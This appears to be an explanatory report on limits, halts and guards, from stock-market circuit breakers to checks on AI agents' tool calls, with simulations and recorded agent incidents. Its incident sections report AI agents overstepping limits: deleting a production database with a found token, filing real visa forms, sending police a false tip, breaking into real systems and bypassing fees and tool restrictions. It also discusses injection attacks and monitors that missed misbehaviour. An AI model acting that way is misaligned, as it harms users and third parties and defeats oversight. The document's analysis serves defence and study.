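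Theory also gives good reason to use halts. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run. Depositors may withdraw money from a sound bank because they fear that others will withdraw first, and investors may sell shares because they fear that nobody will buy later. In the paper's model, a well-chosen halt prevents such a run by curbing excessive trading. The paper proposes a forward-looking halt rule that is strictest when a needless run would do the most damage.

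This model and that of Chen and colleagues seem to contradict each other because they describe different reasons for selling. A halt can stop the selling when investors sell only because others might, but it gives them another reason to hurry when they are selling to reduce their debts or because the news is bad. An exchange can't tell from the price alone which of these is happening, and both may happen on the same day.

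### Justified falls and the width of the limit

Staff can usually check whether a blocked refund or drug dose was correct. Price falls are harder to judge, because nobody knows the correct price. If investors learn that the largest companies in an index will earn much less than expected, an 8% fall may be right, and every trade on the way down may be sensible. A halt would then count as a false alarm by the standard used for refund limits, because it stopped legitimate trades.

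Supporters of halts could reply that investors need time to read bad news even when it is true, and that a halt is therefore useful whether or not the fall in price is justified. Whether a halt counts as a false alarm then depends on what the exchange wants it to do, and exchanges rarely state this precisely enough for anyone to count the false alarms.

If a price falls by 8% and regains most of the loss within an hour, the fall was probably excessive. The recovery doesn't show that a halt worked, though, because a panic that ended by itself would also produce a quick recovery. Im notes a similar difficulty when the Korean sidecar triggers, since the rule can't easily distinguish a real risk of disruption from a brief mismatch between futures and shares or the effect of one large program trade.

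Chen mainly advises setting wider limits in markets where prices ordinarily move more. A 7% fall is seven times the usual daily move for an index that typically moves by 1%, but an 8% fall is less than three times the usual move for one that typically moves by 3%, so a limit at 8% will interrupt a lot of normal trading in the second market. In his model, tightening the limit to calm a volatile market is likely to backfire, because the market then spends more time close to the limit, where the magnet effect is strongest.

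The sidecar figures from 2026 support this advice. A rule that interferes with trading on roughly one day in three is no longer an emergency measure, and investors can plan around it. The exchange could raise the 5% trigger, which dates from 2001, but it would then act later in a real panic.

It is less clear how an exchange should measure ordinary volatility. Chen means the volatility that news about companies and the economy would cause by itself, which nobody can observe directly. A limit that follows recent price moves would widen during a crisis, just when a panic is most likely. A fixed limit that is reviewed regularly seems safer, particularly because investors need to know in advance when trading will stop.

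Chen also thinks it is probably a mistake to base the decision to halt trading on the price level alone, and wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading, such as a sudden lack of buyers or a large gap between a fund's price and the value of the shares it holds. Halts based on this evidence would interrupt fewer justified falls. But investors would find them harder to predict, and the exchange would need reliable data when it is hard to get. On 24 August 2015, for instance, the prices needed to value many funds were missing.

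### Calming people and catching errors

Market-wide halts are poor at catching errors. During Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022, a European index fell just over 4%, less than even China's 5% limit. Knight's faulty router moved 37 stocks by more than 10%, far too few to pull the S&P 500 down by 7%. For such errors, a limit at the firm acts sooner and affects only the firm that made the mistake.

Limit Up-Limit Down is better suited to errors, because it prevents trades at absurd prices in a single stock. For instance, Merrill's erroneous orders briefly cut the prices of two stocks by 99%, which was obviously wrong. A 5% band would block such trades, and the pause gives the firm time to withdraw the order. After a surprising profit warning, the same pause is meant to calm investors, who may resent it.

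The magnet effect also matters much less for limits that catch errors. A program with a bug doesn't sell faster because a limit is near. Other traders might sell faster if they can see the price approaching a public limit, but they can't see how close a bank is to the private limit on its own orders. Firms can therefore set private limits fairly tightly without causing a rush to trade, as long as their own traders don't try to get around them.

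The right length of a pause also depends on what triggered it. After an error, as with a software circuit breaker on payments, the stop should last until somebody has found the cause. A long halt after bad news makes traders more afraid of being unable to sell, so the pause should be long enough for people to read the news but short enough that few feel they must sell before it starts.

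## Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

A guard on an agent's tool calls can often check them against records, such as what a customer paid for a kettle. It can therefore be much stricter than a trading halt without stopping good actions, because an exchange can't look up the right price of a share. Researchers tested many of these guards in 2026, mostly in simulated shops, airlines and banks.

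### From the tool call to the decision

*LEANGUARD*, the guard that grounds each call in trusted evidence, works in four steps.

1. It intercepts the tool call and reads the name of the tool and the arguments, such as the order number and the amount. It treats all of these as unverified.
2. It takes a snapshot of the real records and adds its own log of earlier calls.
3. It evaluates the rules for that tool.
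4. It runs the call or refuses it. A refusal can include the rule that failed and a hint about what to do next.

A permit allows a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules a call out. The guard runs a call only if at least one permit covers it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and no check ends in an error. It therefore blocks the call if data needed for a check is missing.

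For the kettle shop, the complete refund rule could be as follows. Allow a refund only if

- the order is in the shop's records and belongs to the customer who is logged in;
- the amount is a finite number greater than zero;
- the amount is no more than the price in the order record;
- no refund for this order has gone through or is still under way.

If any condition is false, or the guard can't evaluate it, refuse the refund and return the condition that failed.

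If the agent proposes $4,000 for a $40 kettle, the third condition fails. The guard reports the failure, and the agent can retry with $40. The second condition follows *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which describes a guard that accepts a payment only if the amount is a finite real number within range, so infinity, NaN and text all fail. The fourth condition matters when a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. *LEANGUARD* logs each call before running it and keeps the entry if the outcome is unknown, so a retry can't pay the customer twice.

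A cap on an agent's spending also has to be checked before each call. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares ways to cap the cost of an agent's calls to a language model. Limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the cost, because some calls cost far more than others. A guard that adds up the cost after each call lets one call go over the cap. Checking beforehand avoids this but requires estimating the cost, and in one test an estimate that was too low let spending reach about 1.7 times the cap.

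### Which policies a guard can enforce

Checks on individual actions cannot enforce some policies, however well the rules are written. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which policies a guard can enforce if it must decide on each action before the action takes effect and must never block an acceptable one. The policy must be a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a specific action and nothing later can repair it. The guard must also be able to recognize that action from the information it stores.

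A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions. The guard keeps one running total per recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v to recipient k on day w only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. If the cap is $1,000 and the agent has already sent someone $600, a further $500 is the violating action, and the guard blocks it. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that supplied its own date could start a new total whenever it liked.

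The policy "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. In older theory, a monitor can enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation comes. A guard that must decide immediately can't do that, and it can't take back a payment it has let through. If it blocks a payment that would have been confirmed, it raises a false alarm. The practical solution is to require the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property but delays some payments.

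Rule languages can also become too powerful to analyze. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. If the totals only go up, as in spending caps, a program can determine this under some further restrictions. A limit that can never trigger gives no protection, so this is a good reason to keep rules simple.

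### Conditions that need judgement

A guard that enforces a policy against emailing personal information to strangers can easily check the recipient against a list. Checking the text is harder, because a person or a program has to judge whether it contains personal information. If a language model makes that judgment, the guard will raise some false alarms and miss some violations.

Small miss rates also add up. If the judge misses 5% of violations and an agent proposes 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. A comparison of two numbers avoids this problem because it gives the same result on every attempt.

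Ray tested 23 judges on 97 instructions from ordinary tasks and 35 from attacks. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block every instruction. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 attacks to set a threshold for that target and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions.

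Judges do better when they have more context. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that agents without the policy in their instructions broke it in over 98% of the episodes designed to tempt them. With the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 broke it much less often but rejected about 9% of harmless requests. A separately trained guard rejected 6–7.5% of them. These rates are much lower than 78%, but still high for a shop with thousands of honest customers.

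### Rules that raised task success

Some simple rules make agents better at their work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures with the small model gpt-4o-mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

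The rules raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the larger model gpt-5.2, the share of successful runs rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test, and the margin of error puts the gain anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The rules helped because blocking a forbidden change keeps it from spoiling the final database and leaves the agent a chance to do the task properly.

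To count the false alarms, they compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking only if it qualifies | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Charge for baggage according to the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation rule. It was the only rule whose removal lowered the success rate, and removing any one of the others raised it slightly. The baggage rule was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, even though it is as deterministic as the rest, so the owner of a deterministic rule should check a sample of the actions it blocks.

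The gain from extra rules also depends on how many forbidden requests the tools already reject. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools reject many of them, and adding rules lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected requests.

*LEANGUARD* covers more of the same benchmark, with 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof guarantees that the guard applies the rules exactly as written, but not that the rules are right or that the records are true. Five Qwen models, very small to medium-sized, attempted 278 tasks each. Without the guard, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the records, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the guard, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

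The guard stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of such runs, far more than the number of forbidden changes in the unguarded runs. Many of the stopped calls, such as attempts to use the customer's tools, would probably have changed nothing. Another 164, almost a tenth of all stops, broke only two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, so they were false alarms by that policy.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, report a much lower rate of false alarms. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in six fields, including email, finance and customer service. They ran six models on three commercial or open-source agent frameworks, and the best combination succeeded in 74.8% of scenarios. They then added a guard that runs three checks before each tool call, for bad arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. The guard passes the call or returns feedback. After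 two failed retries, it blocks the call and alerts a person.

With the checks added, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed before (19.9%) and failed in 2 of the 429 where it had succeeded (0.5%). Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt without the checks, since agents don't act identically every time. All six models improved, by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, carries out the checks, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. The same model helped to build the scenarios and scored the results, so its scoring may miss the same errors as its checks. The 0.5% is therefore promising for one model supervising another, but it isn't evidence about simple limits.

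### Records that change while the agent plans

An agent may read a record and act on it several seconds later, when the information is no longer true. A common protection gives each record a version number that increases with every change, and refuses the action if the number has changed since the agent read the record. But most changes to a record don't make the action wrong, so this check also refuses valid actions.

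Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this with a test called ShiftGuard. In one of its 16 operations, an agent reads that a copy of some data passed validation and is about to put the copy into use. Before the agent acts, another program either updates an audit number, which is harmless, or marks the validation as failed. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards in a real database, testing each on 1,600 harmless changes.

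| Guard refuses the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The version of this record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column covers all 3,520 trials, including those with harmful changes. The rate of unsafe actions was 0% with each of the three guards and 45.5% when the agent wrote to the database without a guard.

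The blocking rates result largely from the test's design. A change counts as harmless if the conditions still hold afterwards, so a guard that checks those conditions can't block it. The version check blocked 80% because four in five of the harmless changes altered the record itself. In a more realistic test, where 16 programs changed records at random times, the version check wrongly blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

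The condition check also has a serious weakness, which is that it can miss hazards its written conditions do not cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards of this kind, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had just started to use, and the condition check missed all five. The two coarser guards stopped three of them, because those three changed the record, but missed two that happened in other tables. A version check gives some protection against unforeseen hazards but raises many false alarms. The condition check is the better choice for routine actions, though a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's files, may justify using both.

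A version check should use the version number that the surrounding software recorded when the agent read the record. When the check instead used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests, and the number it wrote sometimes happened to match the record's new version.

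The check and the change also have to happen in a single database step. If a program first checks and then writes, another program can change the record in between. When changes were timed to fall in this gap, a separate check was no better than having no check. With random timing, at most 0.2% of attempts led to an unsafe change, so an ordinary test could easily miss the problem.

### The cost of generic rules

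*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which Zheng and colleagues also cite, applied five generic rules to recorded runs without running an agent. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. The rules flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

The rules flagged 347 of 483 recorded attack sequences in one collection (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks in another, AgentDojo (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%.

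The false alarms come mainly from missing approvals in the data. In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, at the start, and never approves any later action, so a rule against payments without approval flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work.

A rule that flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records did better. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The first version accepted any text laid out like an account record, so one planted line defeated it in 94% of the runs it had flagged. A later version accepted only the results of lookups the agent had made, which stopped this attack without adding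 false alarms.

Rules that check actions also miss harm in text. In a third collection, which includes many cases of bad advice and leaked information, the same five rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones. In real business, where faults are rare, nearly all the alarms from such rules would be false.

*LEANGUARD* shows that a very tight policy can stop most attacks but also most legitimate work. On DTap, a set of tests with attacks on agents, the guard let agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the harmless tasks needed almost no changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%.

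### What agents do after a block

Many agents try again when an action is refused without explanation. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that had become unsafe, varied the explanation, and counted how often agents built on four small open models tried the same action again.

| What the agent received | Tried again |
|---|---|
| "The version has changed", with possibly outdated data | 48.2% |
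| "The version has changed", with current data | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with current data | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard still blocked the action if the agent tried again, so the wording changed the number of attempts, not the protection. Fewer attempts are useful because each one takes time, costs money and gives the guard another chance to fail.

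Explanations also help agents to find an acceptable alternative. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, agents that received only a refusal later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions. Agents that were also told which rule had failed and given a hint completed 9.1%. Both figures are low, partly because some actions were forbidden whatever the agent did. In the worst case, an airline task, the same rule kept blocking the agent, which failed in all five attempts.

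The guard can also work out a correction itself. *LEANGUARD* includes a program that searches for a similar call that the rules allow. In recorded refusals, it found one for 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong value, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The search took about two milliseconds. No agent has yet received these corrections during a task. Automatic correction is risky for a limit on amounts. If the guard changed a $4,000 refund to $40 without reporting it, the shop would not learn that its agent misreads prices, and the customer might not be entitled to a refund at all.

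Agents react differently to being blocked, which makes it hard to predict a guard's effect from runs recorded without one. Suppose two agents each propose one forbidden payment in such a run. If a guard blocked the payment, one agent would stop and the other would send the money by another route. The recordings look identical, but the guard would prevent the harm only in the first case.

Ray found this in practice by running an agent 949 times under attack without a guard and 949 times with each of two judges. The first judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. The second blocked 12% of calls and left task success nearly unchanged, at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the second judge stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 22 others succeeded only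 with it. A replay would have counted only the 29. The 70% detection rate of the generic rules comes from a replay, so it doesn't measure how many attacks they would prevent.

### Actions that no guard checks

All these results assume that the action reaches the guard. An agent that can run programs can also change files or contact other computers without making a separate tool call for each step. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight setups, from no control to a control in the operating system. They derived which setup checks which path, then tested four of the paths with real products, using a separate sensor to record what happened.

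Of the 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, a gateway for remote tools alone checks one, controls built into the agent's software check five, and a control in the operating system could in principle check 13. In the tests, a built-in control combined with a gateway checked every tool call, but eight of the 15 test actions did not go through tool calls and took effect unchecked. The operating-system control also missed eight actions, including all the tool calls, because it monitored fewer events than its position allowed.

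A control in the operating system also has less information. It can record that a program opened a file or a connection, but not that the agent was issuing a $4,000 refund. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining controls at different levels. A simpler solution for the kettle shop is to give the agent no way to run programs, so that only its few tools need guarding. Even then, "checked" in these tests means only that the action went through a guard, which may still have wrongly allowed or blocked it.

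### A market of 400 simulated AI traders

A guard on one agent may not be enough when hundreds of agents react to the same event. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Wang and Saxena also simulated a market to estimate what such limits would achieve.

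They first asked three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, what they would do with 300 shares after various price moves, with and without an alarming headline. Each model answered 324 times. They then simulated 400 traders, who each made one decision every four minutes and bought and sold as often as the model had in similar situations. The share was worth $100 throughout, and other investors bought below that price and sold above it.

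Wang and Saxena compared three guards:

- The order freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually steep fall. In the main test, this means a fall within one minute of more than three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary variation) of calm one-minute price moves.
- The loss and position limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and cap its holding at 300 shares.
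- The exchange pause is Limit Up-Limit Down with a 5% band.

The table gives the average deepest price fall, in percent, for traders that follow the DeepSeek model. The three shocks are a false headline, a large sale by another investor, and a larger, faster sale.

| Setting | False headline | Large sale | Larger, faster sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traders | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 AI traders, no guard | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
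| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze and limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the five-minute average at the center of the band fell along with the price. The loss and position limits reduced the fall, but in 6% of the headline runs the price still fell by at least 5%, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The order freeze acted sooner, and with both guards the agents no longer caused or deepened a crash.

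The freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, because the agents' own orders sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it.

| Traders follow | False halts per calm hour, limit at 3 standard deviations | Limit at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The traders based on gpt-5.6-luna didn't trade in calm hours. With 2.4 ten-minute halts in a calm hour, the Gemini traders would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes, which few investors would accept. The looser limit reduces this to 15 minutes and still kept each fall within 1.5 points of its level without AI traders, so it is the better setting here.

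A limit's effect depends on what it makes the agent do as well as on its threshold. The loss limit leaves the agent holding its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and they sold too. Selling may be a sensible way for a single investor to limit a loss, but when hundreds follow the same rule, their sales cause the crash that the limit is supposed to prevent.

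The simulation favors guards that make agents wait, because the other investors always know the share's true value and buy when the price falls below it. If an agent is blocked from selling, the price soon recovers. The guards still helped when Wang and Saxena tested a real loss of 8% in the share's value, but the other investors again knew the new value at once. The model also leaves out the magnet effect, because the agents don't anticipate the freeze.

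Whether the market crashes also depends on timing. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The simulation gives good reason to use a fast guard outside the model, but its figures for crashes and false halts are not forecasts for a real market. A broker could count the false halts on real prices by running the freeze for some weeks without enforcing it, but would have to enforce it to see how the agents trade once their orders are stopped.

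## Recorded accidents with AI agents, and which limits would have stopped them

A limit can work only if an agent's fault appears as an extreme value, and recorded accidents show how often that happens. The useful questions about each accident are which number left its normal range before the harm, what limit would have caught it, how much harm would have remained, and what good work the limit would have blocked. A simple cap would have prevented nearly all the harm in some accidents, but others consisted of a single action that looked ordinary.

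### Fifteen thousand paid calls

A financial company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted record with a null (missing) value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other programs, at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill describes the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), drawing on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Neither the company's name nor the agent's usual number of calls is public.

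The average call cost about $3.33, so no sensible limit on the price of one call would have helped. As at Knight Capital, the loss came from repeating an ordinary action far too often. The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, so the rate cap Churchill imagines, which stops it at about the 200th call, would have taken effect within a minute. The bill would then have been about $670, almost 99% less.

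The right limit on calls per minute is hard to choose, because an agent with thousands of records to check at the end of a month might legitimately make more than 200 calls in a minute. A cap on the calls for each record would avoid this problem. If a record normally takes three calls, a cap of 20 would have stopped the loop after about $67, however many calls the agent was making for other records. The guard would need a way to match each call to its record, which is easy if another program gives the agent one record at a time.

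Besides costing money, the agent disrupted live transactions. It could write directly to the company's billing databases, and a cap of 20 calls would still allow up to 20 bad changes, when one may be enough to do damage. Churchill therefore suggests limiting such an agent's permissions so that it can only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

### A cloud bill of $6,531 in one day

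On 9 May 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a computer network run by hobbyists, because its user wanted to scan the network. According to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the user shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a $6,531.30 bill from AWS for the computers the agent had rented.

The cost per hour left its normal range, averaging $272. Choosing a cap is easier here than for the accounting agent because it doesn't require any history. The user only has to decide how much the scan is worth. At a steady rate of spending, a $100 cap would have stopped the agent after 22 minutes and saved the user more than 98% of the bill. It would also have stopped a useful scan that cost $150, but the user could have raised the cap.

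This calculation assumes that the guard receives the cost data in time. InfoQ (2026) warns that cloud budget controls act when the provider calculates the bill, while an alert on the command that rents a computer acts immediately. Even checking the latest spending before each command would not be enough, because a rented computer keeps adding to the bill after the command has finished. For example, an agent that has spent nothing could rent ten computers at $27 an hour each and pass the check every time.

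The guard should instead reserve the money in advance. If the agent asks for five hours on a computer that costs $10 an hour, the guard deducts $50 from the $100 budget and makes sure the computer shuts down after five hours. InfoQ recommends an even simpler limit: ban large computers from the agent's account. This limit needs no billing data, but it doesn't restrict how many small computers the agent can use.

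Another cloud customer was billed about 13 times their spending cap. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant who had left an access key in a published project. An attacker used the key to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. The account had a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, but the bill came to about $18,400. An attacker caused these charges, but a runaway agent could exceed such a cap in the same way.

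### One call, one database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It ran into a problem with its credentials, searched local files and found an access token with broad powers, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It used this token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

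Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports that an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single call. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

A rate cap would not have helped, because there was only one deletion. The extreme value was the amount of data, but the command named only a storage volume, so a guard would have had to look up what the volume held.

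Even then, a limit on the share of data deleted would not have separated a harmful deletion from a harmless one. Deleting a whole volume removes 100% of its data, whether it holds a company's reservations or an old test. Checking whether programs are still using the volume would work better. Railway could refuse to delete any volume that has received new data in the past day, which would have protected a database that was taking reservations. The rule would also block the deletion of a test volume that someone had finished with an hour earlier, but waiting a day to delete it does little harm.

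This guard would have to run at Railway, because a list of allowed tools in Cursor might not have stopped a command the agent sent with a token it had found in a file. The backups failed together with the database, so they needed separate protection too. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy at another company, it could have restored most of its data whatever happened at Railway.

Railway later reported that it had recovered the data, and it added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news. The delay needs no threshold, so nobody has to guess how much deletion is normal. Legitimate deletions still go through, but later. For a rare and irreversible action, a delay is a better safeguard than a size limit, provided somebody notices the mistake before the deletion takes effect.

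A rate cap is more useful when an agent deletes things one at a time. In February 2026, an agent deleted emails from its user's inbox. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would not have prevented this, but a user who noticed within the hour would have lost at most 20 emails. The same cap would make an intended clean-up of 2,000 old newsletters take about four days. Moving emails to a trash folder protects the user just as well and lets the agent work at full speed.

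### When the right number is zero

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice versions of the website failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). A cap of one application in total would have prevented 19 of them, but a cap of one a day might have prevented none if the agents sent them on different days.

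Twenty forms over several months is not an extreme number for a government website, or for an agent whose job is to fill in forms. The number was wrong only because the agents should have sent none. A ratio to the expected number can't be used here, because the expected number is zero and the guard would have to divide by it. A limit of zero is a prohibition, so the guard has to detect the forbidden action rather than count it. It could easily have done this by comparing the web address with that of the practice site and blocking forms sent anywhere else.

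The false police tip is a harder case for simple limits. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was in a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's entry, which begins "I may have information regarding this case". The model claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

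The agent sent one short message through a form meant for short messages, so there was no unusual number for a range, size or rate check to catch. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

A ban on submitting forms would have stopped the tip, but also much of the test, because websites use forms for searches and bookings as well as for messages to the police. A narrower limit could have allowed forms only on approved websites, but then the pages could no longer have been chosen at random. Running the test on copies of web pages on Anthropic's own computers would have been safer still, since nothing submitted there reaches anyone.

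The police website's filter limited the harm. It marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the agent had given a more believable story and a contact address, it might have wasted detectives' time.

### Break-ins during security tests

Some of the most serious recorded cases also came from tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to find a secret on a practice machine and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected.

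The task was to attack computers, so neither the kind of action nor the number of attempts was a clear sign of trouble. The clearest sign was the number of connections to the outside world, which, again, should have been zero. A guard that stopped the exercise at the first such connection would have prevented all four incidents, and it would not have blocked any legitimate work in an exercise meant to be isolated.

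This guard is nearly the same as the isolation that failed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if that isolation had worked. The guard is useful only as a second barrier with its own configuration, because a mistake in a shared setting would disable both.

Other limits would have done less. In one incident, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A cap on downloads might have reduced the amount taken, but it would have taken effect only after the model had broken in. The four incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours of work, so an eight-hour limit would have cut all seven short. But some of the damage may have come earlier, and the limit would also have stopped every legitimate exercise of that length.

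Anthropic also tested whether monitors that judge a model's behavior would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious of the three cases studied in depth, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. A count of outside connections avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, but it works only where every connection is forbidden, and most useful agents need some.

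One guard that Anthropic has since added combines the two approaches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### How much overreach is a matter of quantity?

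Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found in October 2026 that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. This rate alone doesn't show how many of those runs a limit would have stopped. A limit can catch an agent that does too much of something allowed, such as spending $500 when it may spend only $100. It is little help when the action itself is forbidden, such as reading a file the agent has no right to read, because the size of the file hardly matters.

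The cases that Anthropic has published are mostly of the second kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

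Each group is defined by the kind of action, and none by its amount or speed. Bot Mutiny reports one case in which a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Skipping the fee would have left the model further from triggering a spending cap than paying it.

Cyera's wider collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 65 incidents in which agents deleted something, 30 in which they disrupted a service or physical equipment, and 19 in which users lost money. Cyera sells data security products, and its count is more useful as a list of cases to investigate than as a statistic. If the mix is roughly right, though, the runaway bills that spending caps are best at preventing are a small part of the problem. Deletions matter more, and a limit's effect on them depends on whether the agent removes a thousand files one by one or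 a whole database in a single call.

### Why the record makes limits look better, or worse

Public cases probably overstate the share of faults that a limit could catch, because people notice extreme values such as a $50,000 bill or a car rental system with no reservations. The police tip, by contrast, went unnoticed for 72 days, until Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. There are probably many more small, ordinary-looking mistakes that nobody has found.

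But the record also understates how often limits work, as it does with industrial guards, because journalists rarely write about an agent that hits a $100 cap and stops.

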